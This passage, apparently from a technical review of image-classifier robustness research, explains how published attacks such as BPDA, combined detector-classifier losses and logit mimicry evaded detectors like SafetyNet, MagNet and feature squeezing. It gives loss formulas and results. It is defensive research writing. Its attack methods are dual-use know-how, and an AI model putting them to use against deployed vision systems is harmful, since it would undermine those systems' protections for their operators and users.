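If tested only against these two attacks, the replica would have looked as resistant as Lu and colleagues believed SafetyNet to be. However, the two weaker attacks differed from the successful one in method as well as access. Neither took the detector into account while building its examples, and one used a single step, while the successful attack used hundreds.

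### How much the noise helps

Hashemi and colleagues isolated the effect of the noise in a separate experiment on an MNIST classifier with no detector. They repeated 100 test images 2,100 times and trained one substitute on noisy copies and another on exact copies. They then ran the same search on each substitute. The mean L2 distortion was 1.57 with noise and 3.10 without it. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with full access to the classifier, needed 1.25.

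Noise roughly halved the distortion, and an attacker without access to the parameters needed only about a quarter more distortion than one with access. Because this classifier had intact gradients, the comparison measures how well noise helps a substitute imitate a smooth model. There is no matching comparison for the quantised detector. As a rough estimate, SafetyNet doubles the distortion an attacker needs, from 1.57 without a detector to 3.37, although the two experiments may have used different classifiers.

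### The companion test on Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images from lists of random numbers. For each input, the defence searches for the generated image that most resembles it and gives that image to the classifier. The search should discard adversarial changes, because the generator has learned to produce only natural-looking digits. The defence also treats an input as suspicious if it differs greatly from the generated image, a difference called the reconstruction error.

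Stochastic substitute training worked less well here. It was tested on only 15 images and succeeded on 80% of them, with a mean L2 distortion of 4.00 and an average time of 156 seconds per image. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the generator removes much of the added noise before the image reaches the classifier. Many different noisy inputs then produce almost the same logits, so the substitute has little to learn from.

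A simpler attack did better. They trained a network on very noisy digits with their true labels, without querying Defense-GAN, and used the defence only to check candidates. The attack fooled the classifier on all 100 images, at a mean distortion of 3.23. Each example had to work three times in a row because Defense-GAN's search is partly random.

The detector accepted all 100 adversarial examples, but its threshold was very lenient. Hashemi and colleagues had set it at 0.0536, the largest reconstruction error among 9,713 correctly classified natural images, so it rejected none of those. The adversarial examples' errors averaged 0.0157 and went no higher than 0.0431. A stricter threshold would have caught some of them but would also have rejected some natural images, and the paper doesn't report how many.

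### Approximating the gradient when the attacker has the code

An attacker who has the system's code and parameters doesn't need to train a substitute model by querying the system. The attacker can instead use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method from Athalye and colleagues that keeps the defence's exact output and approximates only its gradient. The name refers to the backward pass, the calculation of how each pixel affects a network's output.

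In the simplest case, a defence cleans an image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression, and the cleaned image is nearly identical to the original. The attacker runs the real cleaning step, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies that gradient to the original, as if cleaning had changed nothing. The gradient's direction is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

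An attacker who used BPDA against SafetyNet would have both the exact code and the useful slope of a gentle sigmoid, and so would avoid the compromise between them that hampered Lu and colleagues.

The narrow kernel is a separate obstacle because its gradient, though it exists, can be tiny. BPDA can also replace parts that are already differentiable, so an attacker could try a wider kernel in the backward pass. There is some evidence that kernels of this type do not stop gradient attacks by themselves. Sotgiu and colleagues broke their own unquantised RBF detector with gradient descent at larger perturbations. At each update, they doubled the step size ten times and kept the best result.

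Athalye and colleagues did not test SafetyNet, because they took their cases only from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, with a success rate of 45%. They found adversarial images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce, which a perfect version of its search would leave unchanged. The real search is imperfect and altered them, which made the attack harder.

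BPDA and stochastic substitute training were both used to attack the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which combined thermometer encoding with training on adversarial examples. BPDA cut its accuracy to 30% at an L∞ budget of 0.031, which allows an L2 distortion of at most about 1.7. Stochastic substitute training had no fixed budget and fooled the classifier on all 100 images, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.79 using four substitutes with different noise levels. With only one substitute, the mean was about 3.5. Access to the parameters probably lets an attacker make smaller changes, but the two attacks had different aims, so the figures don't measure that advantage exactly.

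### What the replica leaves open

Lu and colleagues had argued that the attacker faces an intractable search. But a modest search defeated the replica, which had the same main parts as SafetyNet, so quantised codes and an RBF kernel are not enough to make evasion infeasible. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to rule out every attack, and one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail.

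It is less certain how easily an attacker could bypass the original systems. This experiment did not include attacks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions, and MNIST images are small and simple. Hashemi and colleagues write that their attack works however the thresholds are chosen, but they report results for only one choice. They also do not report the kernel width, and a wide kernel would be easier to imitate than a narrow one.

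The missing false positive rate also matters, because a lenient detector is easier to evade. An accuracy of 95.15% means an error rate of 4.85%, which would also be the false positive rate if the test contained only natural images. If the test contained equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 9.7%.

This appears to be the only published attack on SafetyNet's full design. Four years later, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still described SafetyNet as relatively robust to attacks on the classifier and detector together.

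*Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (Joosse, 2021) is the closest later test, but it simplified SafetyNet by replacing the RBF kernel with a linear SVM and removing the quantisation. It used a solver, rather than gradients, to either find an undetected adversarial example within a given distance or prove that none exists. With the detector on the hidden layer of a small MNIST network, the solver found one within 0.002 per pixel for 116 of 200 images.

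Much of that result comes from the classifier. With a different detector, the solver found undetected examples for all 200 images, so the classifier must have mislabeled some input within 0.002 of every one. The linear SVM therefore blocked all such examples for the other 84 images, but it also rejected 26% of natural images in a separate test. Joosse removed both of the features that hide SafetyNet's gradient, so the experiment tests detection from hidden activations but not the gradient masking.

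Some later designs use randomness to deny the attacker a fixed target. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) argues that even a near-perfect detector is insufficient if the attacker knows it completely, and proposes choosing detectors at random from a large bank. Randomness might make a substitute harder to train, but Hashemi and colleagues still fooled a classifier that randomly deletes half of an image's pixels, succeeding on all 100 test images. The mean L2 distortion was 2.13 when the classifier had to be right in more than 50 of 100 runs to count as correct, and 2.96 when it had to be right in more than 90.

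## Ten detectors of 2017 and their combinations

SafetyNet was designed to hide its gradient. Most other detectors of the time were not, so an attacker who knew their parameters needed only a suitable loss function to attack them with gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Evading two of them required visibly larger changes to MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-10 the altered photographs always looked the same as the originals.

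All the attacks were targeted. Carlini and Wagner judged a detector mainly by how much it raised the mean L2 distortion of the adversarial examples that got past it, compared with an unprotected classifier.

### Second networks

Three of the detectors use a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues train a classifier with N classes and make an adversarial version of every training image. They then train a new classifier on both sets, with an extra class, N + 1, for the adversarial images. Gong, Wang and Ku leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to distinguish original images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues train a subnetwork to make the same distinction, but it takes the classifier's hidden activations as input.

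On MNIST, the detectors of Grosse and Gong caught about 98% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not try to evade them. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70%, with a false positive rate of 40%. Metzen's detector caught 99% of examples from two simple attacks, but only 81% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, at a false positive rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train, so a better-tuned version might do somewhat better.

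Grosse's system is a single classifier with one extra class, so an attacker who knows the system can run the standard attack on it and pick one of the real classes as the target. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Gong's and Metzen's systems have two networks, which the attacker must fool together. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) the detector's single logit, which is positive when the detector considers the image more likely adversarial than not. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function with N + 1 outputs:

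G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ, for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ, for the extra class N + 1

Suppose the logits are 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for frog. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra output is (1 + 0.5) × 9 = 13.5, the largest of the four, so G labels the image adversarial. If Z_D is −0.5, the extra output is (1 − 0.5) × 9 = 4.5, so G labels the image "cat". An attacker who gets G to label the image "dog" has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and can run the standard attack on G without choosing a separate weight for the detector.

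The attack's loss compares the target's output with the largest of the others, so gradient descent works on whichever obstacle is currently larger, the classifier or the detector. With outputs of 13.5, 9, 4 and 1, the largest is the extra output, which represents the detector. Once dog is the classifier's top class, the extra output exceeds dog's by (Z_D + 1) · Z_dog − Z_dog = Z_D · Z_dog. If dog's logit is positive, this difference is negative exactly when the detector accepts the image.

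The construction fails if the largest logit is negative. With a largest logit of −2 and Z_D at 0.5, the extra output is −3, so G assigns the image to an ordinary class even though the detector rejects it. The attacker can prevent this by adding the same constant to all the classifier's logits, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

The scale of G matters, as the scale of the original loss does, because a single constant c has to suit the whole search. If G used the detector's probability instead of its logit, the slope would be 0.25 at the threshold but only 0.000045 at Z_D = 10, so a value of c that suited one point would be wrong by a factor of more than 5,000 at the other. Carlini and Wagner therefore built G from logits, which makes it mostly linear.

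With G, the attack succeeded on every image against Gong's detector, at a mean distortion of 2.31 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Grosse's and Gong's detectors raised the distortion by less than 5%, and Metzen's detector raised it from 0.169 to 0.227.

Attackers with limited knowledge did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained a copy of Grosse's system on each half, attacked one copy and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at a distortion of 5.3. Transfer between two unprotected classifiers also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distortion of 5.1, so the detector added only about 0.2 to the distortion needed for transfer.

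For Metzen's detector, Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Adversarial examples that the classifier barely assigned to the target label transferred between two copies of the detector 84% of the time. Raising the confidence of the examples increased this rate to 98%, but also increased their distortion by 28%. Carlini and Wagner report this test on MNIST, although Metzen and colleagues designed the detector for CIFAR-10.

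### Principal components and the black border of MNIST

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called components. It orders the components by how much the training images vary along each one, from most to least. MNIST images have 784 pixels and so 784 components. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples have unusually large weights on the last components, and proposed detecting them this way.

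Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and looked for its cause. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so pixels near the border are 0 in almost every natural image. Because these pixels hardly vary, PCA ranks the components made from them last. The last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. A standard attack raises some border pixels slightly above 0, which gives these components weights that natural images almost never have.

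The detector therefore relied on the layout of the MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, where the photographs fill the frame, the same analysis showed no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the border can leave it unchanged.

Bhagoji and colleagues used PCA differently, training a classifier on only the first K components so that changes to the others would have no effect. Carlini and Wagner built 26 such classifiers, with K between 9 and 784. The most robust used 25 components and required nearly three times as much distortion to fool as the one that used all 784. However, these were fully connected networks, which are easier to fool than convolutional ones. An ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to attack.

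To rule out the architecture as the explanation, Carlini and Wagner also reduced images to their first K principal components, converted them back into images and fed them to a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than one that received the original images. Their adversarial examples changed only the first K components, so the examples also passed Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, which looks for changes in the last components.

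Li and Li applied PCA to the hidden layers instead. They gave each convolutional layer a linear SVM and accepted an image only if every SVM accepted it. Against an early attack by Szegedy and colleagues, the first SVM caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 62% on MNIST and wrongly rejected 37% of natural images. Five independent SVMs with that false positive rate would together reject 90% of natural images. The full chain rejected 92% of them on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

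### Comparing distributions

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a test for a whole batch of images, based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets differ. The defender computes this difference between the batch and a set of natural images, then pools the two sets and splits them at random many times. If the original split gives a larger difference than nearly all the random ones, the batch probably contains adversarial examples.

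Batches made up entirely of adversarial examples passed this test, even though the attacker had made no effort to evade it. The test found no significant difference with 100 images on MNIST or with all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10.

Kernel density estimation, proposed by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, tests one image at a time. It compares the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, h(x), with the outputs for training images that carry the label t the classifier has just assigned:

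KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σₛ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here Xₜ is the set of training images with label t, and s ranges over this set. The score is high if many of these images are close to x, and the detector rejects an image whose score is too low. An adversarial example labelled "dog" should get a low score because its hidden activations do not resemble those of real dog images.

On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples had higher density scores than the natural images they came from. A high score is supposed to indicate a natural image, so no threshold could make the detector useful. On MNIST, the detector did catch the standard attack, and Carlini and Wagner had to design an attack against it.

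Their attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker ignores the detector and finds an image that the classifier gives the target label. The detector usually rejects this image. In the second phase, the attacker starts from it and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), where ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

The term ℓ is the usual loss on the classifier's logits. The new term ℓ₂ adds a penalty until the image's density reaches the target set by m. Splitting the search lets the attacker use one value of c to change the label and another to evade the detector.

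This kernel, like SafetyNet's, is almost flat far from the stored examples, but taking its logarithm fixes that. For a single training image at distance d, the negative logarithm of the kernel is d²/σ², whose slope increases with distance, so the attacker has a clear direction to follow even from far away. An attacker cannot simply take the logarithm of SafetyNet's score, because that score mixes positive and negative weights.

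The attack worked on MNIST at a mean distortion of 3.81, which is about where people begin to notice the changes. Carlini and Wagner had set the threshold m to the median for the training images, so each adversarial example had to look more typical than half of them. A practical detector has to accept far more than half of natural images, so a smaller distortion would probably be enough to evade it.

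To save time, they compared each image with only 100 randomly chosen training images. This suggested that an attacker wouldn't need the defender's data, and a further test confirmed it. When the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker used the other 5%, the attack worked equally well at the same distortion.

### Randomised predictions

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. The defender runs the classifier on the same image many times, with different units switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary:

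U(x) = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)‖²

Fᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run i, and L is the number of runs. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and, on MNIST, rejected any image with U above 0.02. If 29 runs are certain of "dog" and one is certain of "cat", U is 1 − (29² + 1²)/30² ≈ 0.064, which is high enough for the image to be rejected.

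The detector caught 75% of standard adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first tried the construction that had worked before, replacing the detector's logit in G with U(x) minus its threshold, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. U is calculated from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c worked for the whole search.

They then dropped U from the loss altogether. An image passes if all the random networks confidently agree on its label, so they drew K networks with different units switched off, held these fixed and added up the ordinary logit losses:

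ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_Zⱼ(x′), for j = 1 to K

Each term falls as one network's prediction moves towards the target label. If enough sampled networks classify the input as "dog", a new one that the defender draws will probably do so too. This attack evaded the defence 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 3.68 on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1. This is the largest relative increase in the study, but a distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by only about 2% of the pixel range. The attacker has to fool networks that have not been sampled yet, which is much like transferring an example to an unknown model. Transferable examples on CIFAR-10 already need about four times the usual distortion.

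Examples built this way transfer well for the same reason. On MNIST, 90% of them also fooled a system trained on different data, and 98% did at a distortion of 4.23. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

The tenth defence, also from Li and Li, blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block. Blurring corrected 80% of the standard adversarial examples on MNIST. But the blur is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer at the start of the network, and an attacker who includes that layer in the gradient calculation needs no extra distortion.

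The mean distortions reported for these attacks were:

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Subnetwork (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
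| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 | about 5 |

The unprotected figure for dropout on CIFAR-10 is derived from the reported fivefold increase. It differs from the unprotected figure for Metzen's detector, and the reason is unclear. Results on MNIST are a poor guide to results on CIFAR-10. Evading the kernel density detector took more distortion than evading any other detector on MNIST, but the same detector was useless on CIFAR-10.

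### Feature squeezing

Because single detectors give so little protection, a defender might try to combine several. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of two of these had combined parts that were meant to cover each other's weaknesses.

One of these is feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which checks whether the classifier treats simplified copies of an image like the original. One copy has fewer colour levels (only black and white on MNIST), which removes small changes to many pixels. Another copy replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels.

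The score is the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the probabilities for the original and those for a copy. It ranges from 0 to 2, and the detector uses the largest score among the copies. With a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples from a range of standard attacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 85% with a false positive rate of 5%.

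An attacker can evade feature squeezing without taking it into account. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks with the confidence κ raised above the 10 that Xu and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50, and the mean distortion rose from 0.27 to 1.42. On MNIST, the success rate rose from 0% to 87% at κ = 40, with a distortion of 3.59.

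High confidence helps an adversarial example evade the detector because probabilities saturate. Suppose the wrong class leads by 40 in logits before squeezing, and squeezing cuts that lead by three quarters, to 10. The wrong class still has a probability of about 0.99995, so the detector's score is about 0.0001, well below the threshold.

He and colleagues attacked the squeezers directly. Gradients pass through the median filter, so they included it in the classifier. Colour reduction blocks gradients, as SafetyNet's quantisation does, so they searched for adversarial examples without it, checked after every step whether the colour-reduced image was also misclassified, and restarted several times from random points. Against the full detector, they followed the gradients for both the original and smoothed images and kept only examples that scored below 0.3076, a threshold from Xu and colleagues'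 earlier work.

These untargeted attacks succeeded on every image. The mean distortions were:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attacker needed 23% more distortion to evade the combination than to evade colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the attacker appears to have needed less, which can hardly be a real effect, because an image that gets the same wrong label with and without colour reduction also defeats colour reduction alone. The distortion of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is probably too high because the search missed smaller changes, a risk whenever an attacker has no gradient to follow. An earlier version of *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes another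 search, which works directly on colour-reduced images. It also succeeded on every MNIST image at one bit, but with a distortion of 7.49 instead of 3.86.

Xu and colleagues replied that the threshold in this attack was about a hundred times more lenient than their final one. They reran the attack on their own MNIST classifier with the threshold at 0.0029. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, on 44% when the target was the next digit, and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. Many of the altered digits looked obviously suspicious. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted attacks on none.

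The threshold clearly matters, but the 1% figure may understate what an attacker could do, because Xu and colleagues appear to have clipped the finished examples to the limit instead of searching within it. MNIST also favours this defence, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push such a pixel across the cutoff at 0.5. Colour photographs lack this margin, and Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on them.

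Choosing the black-and-white cutoff at random reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised it to 47%, with larger changes to the images. Attacking several sampled versions of a random defence together had also worked against dropout.

### An ensemble of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, build on the observation that adversarial images of a given class tend to be misclassified into a few particular classes. For each of the ten classes, they group the wrong labels that account for at least 80% of these errors, then train one specialist on that group and another on the remaining classes. A general classifier brings the total to 21 networks. Each class is covered by exactly one specialist in each pair, so 10 specialists and the general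 classifier can vote for it.

If all 11 networks that learned a class vote for it, the system averages their probabilities. If no class gets all 11 votes, the system averages the probabilities from all 21 networks, which limits its confidence. For example, the 10 specialists that never learned the class "dog" should give it almost no probability, so the average for "dog" can reach only about one half. The system rejects images that it classifies with low confidence.

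An attacker can evade the ensemble by making all 11 classifiers agree. He et al. did this by adding up the losses of the generalist and every specialist whose classes include the target, much as Carlini and Wagner had done for dropout. They counted an adversarial example as a success only if the ensemble's confidence exceeded 0.9997, its average on natural images. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, with a mean distortion of 3.87.

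Fooling a single classifier with an equally natural level of confidence took a distortion of 3.65, so the ensemble raised the required distortion by 6%. In the earlier version, the examples had to win all the votes but did not have to reach that confidence. The distortion was then 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. Much of the ensemble's apparent benefit disappeared when both systems had to be as confident as they are on natural images.

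*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, a 2020 follow-up, is more favourable to specialists. It reports that attacks with full knowledge succeeded considerably less often against them than against a single network or an ordinary ensemble. He et al. put no limit on the distortion, so their 100% success rate does not show how the ensemble would do if distortion were held to a small fixed limit.

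### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a detector with a step that repairs the image. Both use autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input from a simpler internal representation. Because the autoencoders are trained only on natural images, they should reproduce unusual ones badly. MagNet rejects an image if the reproduction differs too much from it. On CIFAR-10, it also rejects an image if the classifier's outputs for the two versions differ too much. If the image passes, the classifier receives the reproduction instead of the original.

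The two parts should complement each other, with the detector rejecting large changes and the repair step removing small ones. They roughly did so in tests on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who ignored MagNet. As the confidence of the adversarial examples rose, the repair step became less effective and the detector became more effective. Together they stopped more than 80% of the examples at every confidence level.

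Meng and Chen conceded that MagNet could not withstand an attacker who knew all its parameters. They proposed training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random for the repair step. An attacker who knew the design but not the choice would then have to fool all eight. In their test, MagNet still classified about 81% of adversarial examples correctly.

However, the attacker in that test targeted only one autoencoder. MagNet's accuracy was about 0% when it picked that autoencoder and about 92% when it picked any of the other seven. The average is 7/8 × 92%, or about 81%, so the figure mostly measures the chance that the attacker targeted the wrong autoencoder. The experiment did not test an attack on several autoencoders together, and it left out the detectors because the standard attack could not handle them.

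Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, supplied the missing attack. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, without access to the defender's 16, and minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

Rⱼ(x′) is the image after repair by autoencoder j, and ℓ is the usual logit loss, here with κ = 1. Dⱼ is detector j's score and τⱼ its threshold, so a detector adds to the loss only when it rejects the image. The attackers searched for c and d together. They set their own thresholds to reject 1% of natural images, ten times the defender's rate, which left a margin for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's.

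The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and on all CIFAR-10 images. The mean distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection, because autoencoders trained for the same task on similar images were enough alike for adversarial examples to transfer between them.

### Why weak tests need not add up

For their third combination, He and colleagues joined three detectors not designed to work together: Gong's network, Metzen's subnetwork and Feinman's kernel density test. The system rejected an image if any of the three did. The attackers again used the function G, but replaced Z_D with the highest of the three detector scores, so the search always worked to lower that score. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

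The hope behind such a combination is that the detectors fail on different images. If each of the three missed half of all adversarial examples, independently of the others, only one in eight would get past them all. He and colleagues checked how far this holds by building examples against one detector and trying them on the other two:

| Examples built against | Also fool Gong | Also fool Metzen | Also fool Feinman |
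|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

About half of the examples that evaded either Gong's or Metzen's network also evaded the other, which the attacker had not targeted. Nearly all of them also evaded the kernel density test, as expected from its poor results on CIFAR-10. The combination therefore consisted of two similar networks and a test that added little. Detectors with less in common might do better, but the experiment does not show how much better.

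Even fully independent detectors would not multiply the size of the change an attacker must make, because the attacker searches for one image that evades all of them at once. Suppose that evading each of two detectors requires moving the image 0.10 in some direction. If the two directions coincide, one move of 0.10 evades both. If they are perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions nearly are, the attacker needs a move of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. The required distance rises steeply only if changing the image to evade one detector makes the other more likely to flag it.

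Under these simplifying assumptions, a hundred unrelated detectors would raise the distortion only tenfold, from 0.10 to 1.0. If any single detector can reject an image, the false positive rate grows much faster than the distortion. If each detector wrongly rejected 5% of natural images, independently of the others, three together would reject 14% and a hundred would reject more than 99%.

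## Statistical tests, and attacks that imitate natural inputs

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) introduced a test that, like feature squeezing, compares an image with altered copies of itself. The test adds noise to an image, measures how the logits shift, and rejects the image if the shift is typical of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of standard adversarial examples with a false positive rate below 1%. Two groups soon evaded it by making adversarial examples whose logits resembled those of natural images. Attackers later used the same idea to evade tests of hidden activations and of whole batches.

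### How noise exposes a standard attack

Roth and colleagues start from the idea that a standard attack fits its change to the exact pixels of one image. Adding noise to those pixels weakens the change and raises the true class's score relative to the attacker's label. On average, the true class gains more than any other class, so the direction of the shift can reveal the attack even though noise rarely restores the correct label.

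Let p be the label the classifier predicts, i any other class and η (eta) the noise. The test measures how much class i gains on class p:

sᵢ(x) = average over η of [ (Z(x+η)ᵢ − Z(x+η)ₚ) − (Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₚ) ]

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test standardises each shift. It subtracts the mean shift μ for natural images with that pair of classes and divides by the standard deviation σ. It rejects the image if, for any class i,

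(sᵢ(x) − μₚᵢ) / σₚᵢ ≥ τₚᵢ

Here τ (tau) is the threshold for the pair. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that its logits are 9 for dog and 7 for cat. Over many noisy copies, the logits average 8 for dog and 7.5 for cat. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, a shift of 1.5. If the shift for natural dog images averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised value is 3. With τ set to 2.5, the test would reject the image and suggest "cat" as the true label.

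The test caught 99.1% of PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a wide ResNet, while rejecting 0.2% of natural images. It caught 95.0% and 93.8% on two smaller networks, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, at a budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6%.

Roth and colleagues also tried the test against an attacker who knew about it. This attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step, much as Carlini and Wagner had done when attacking dropout. The detection rate on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. Roth and colleagues concluded that the test held up well.

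### Why averaging over noise was not enough

Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness in this attack by rearranging the statistic:

sᵢ(x) = average over η of [ Z(x+η)ᵢ − Z(x+η)ₚ ] + [ Z(x)ₚ − Z(x)ᵢ ]

The first bracket is large if noise often changes the label. The second is the predicted class's lead on the image without noise, which is large if the classifier is very confident. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops near a class boundary, where the lead is small but noise easily flips the label. PGD keeps increasing the error, which can produce a far larger lead than natural images have. If dog leads cat by 25 and noise cuts the lead to 15, the shift is 10, even if every noisy copy is still labelled "dog".

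Averaging over noise makes the wrong label more stable but does not limit the model's confidence in it. To pass the test, an adversarial example should have about the same stability and confidence as a natural image.

### Logit mimicry

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, achieved both by giving the attacker natural logits to copy. For each class t, the attacker collects natural images that the classifier assigns to t and averages their logits into a profile hₜ. Averaging the logits of noisy versions gives a second profile, h′ₜ. The attacker then minimises

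α · D( Z(x′), hₜ ) + (1 − α) · D( Z(x′+η), h′ₜ )

where D measures how far apart two lists of logits are and α is 0.25. PGD keeps the image within the budget.

This loss avoids the conflict between fooling the classifier and satisfying the detector. The classifier's label and the test both depend only on the logits, so if a picture of a cat has the logits of a typical dog, the classifier labels it "dog" and the test treats it like a typical dog. Neither has any other information that would reveal the error. The attacker also has many images to search, because the classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to ten logits.

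Hosseini and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They ran the test at four noise levels, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1, and chose settings at which each attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The detection rates at a 5% false positive rate were:

| Noise level | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
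| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The bottom row supports the explanation from Tramèr and colleagues. At a noise level of 10, the copies are almost pure noise once their pixels are clipped to the valid range, so their logits carry little information about the image. The test must therefore detect the standard attack mainly because the attack produces excessively high confidence, and averaging over noise hardly helps the attacker at this noise level.

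Logit mimicry also pushed the detection rate below the false positive rate, so the test rejected natural images more often than adversarial ones. This is probably because the attacker aims every example at the average dog profile, while real dog images vary around it.

### Retraining the detector

A detector could learn to recognise examples that are too typical. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that takes the ten logits of the image and the ten average logits of its noisy copies. When trained on standard adversarial examples, the network caught at most 1.6% of mimicry examples at a 5% false positive rate, but it caught 62.7% after they trained it on mimicry examples.

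The attacker then added the new detector's loss to the mimicry loss. Every example still fooled the classifier, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%.

Next, they alternated between attacking the detector and training it on the resulting adversarial examples, for 25 rounds with 1,000 new examples in each. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those from a new attack aimed at it, so the training had not made new attacks much harder to find.

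Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiment cannot prove this because it tested only one small detector on one classifier, but the small number of logits is a good reason to expect other detectors of this kind to fail too.

### Copying one image instead of an average

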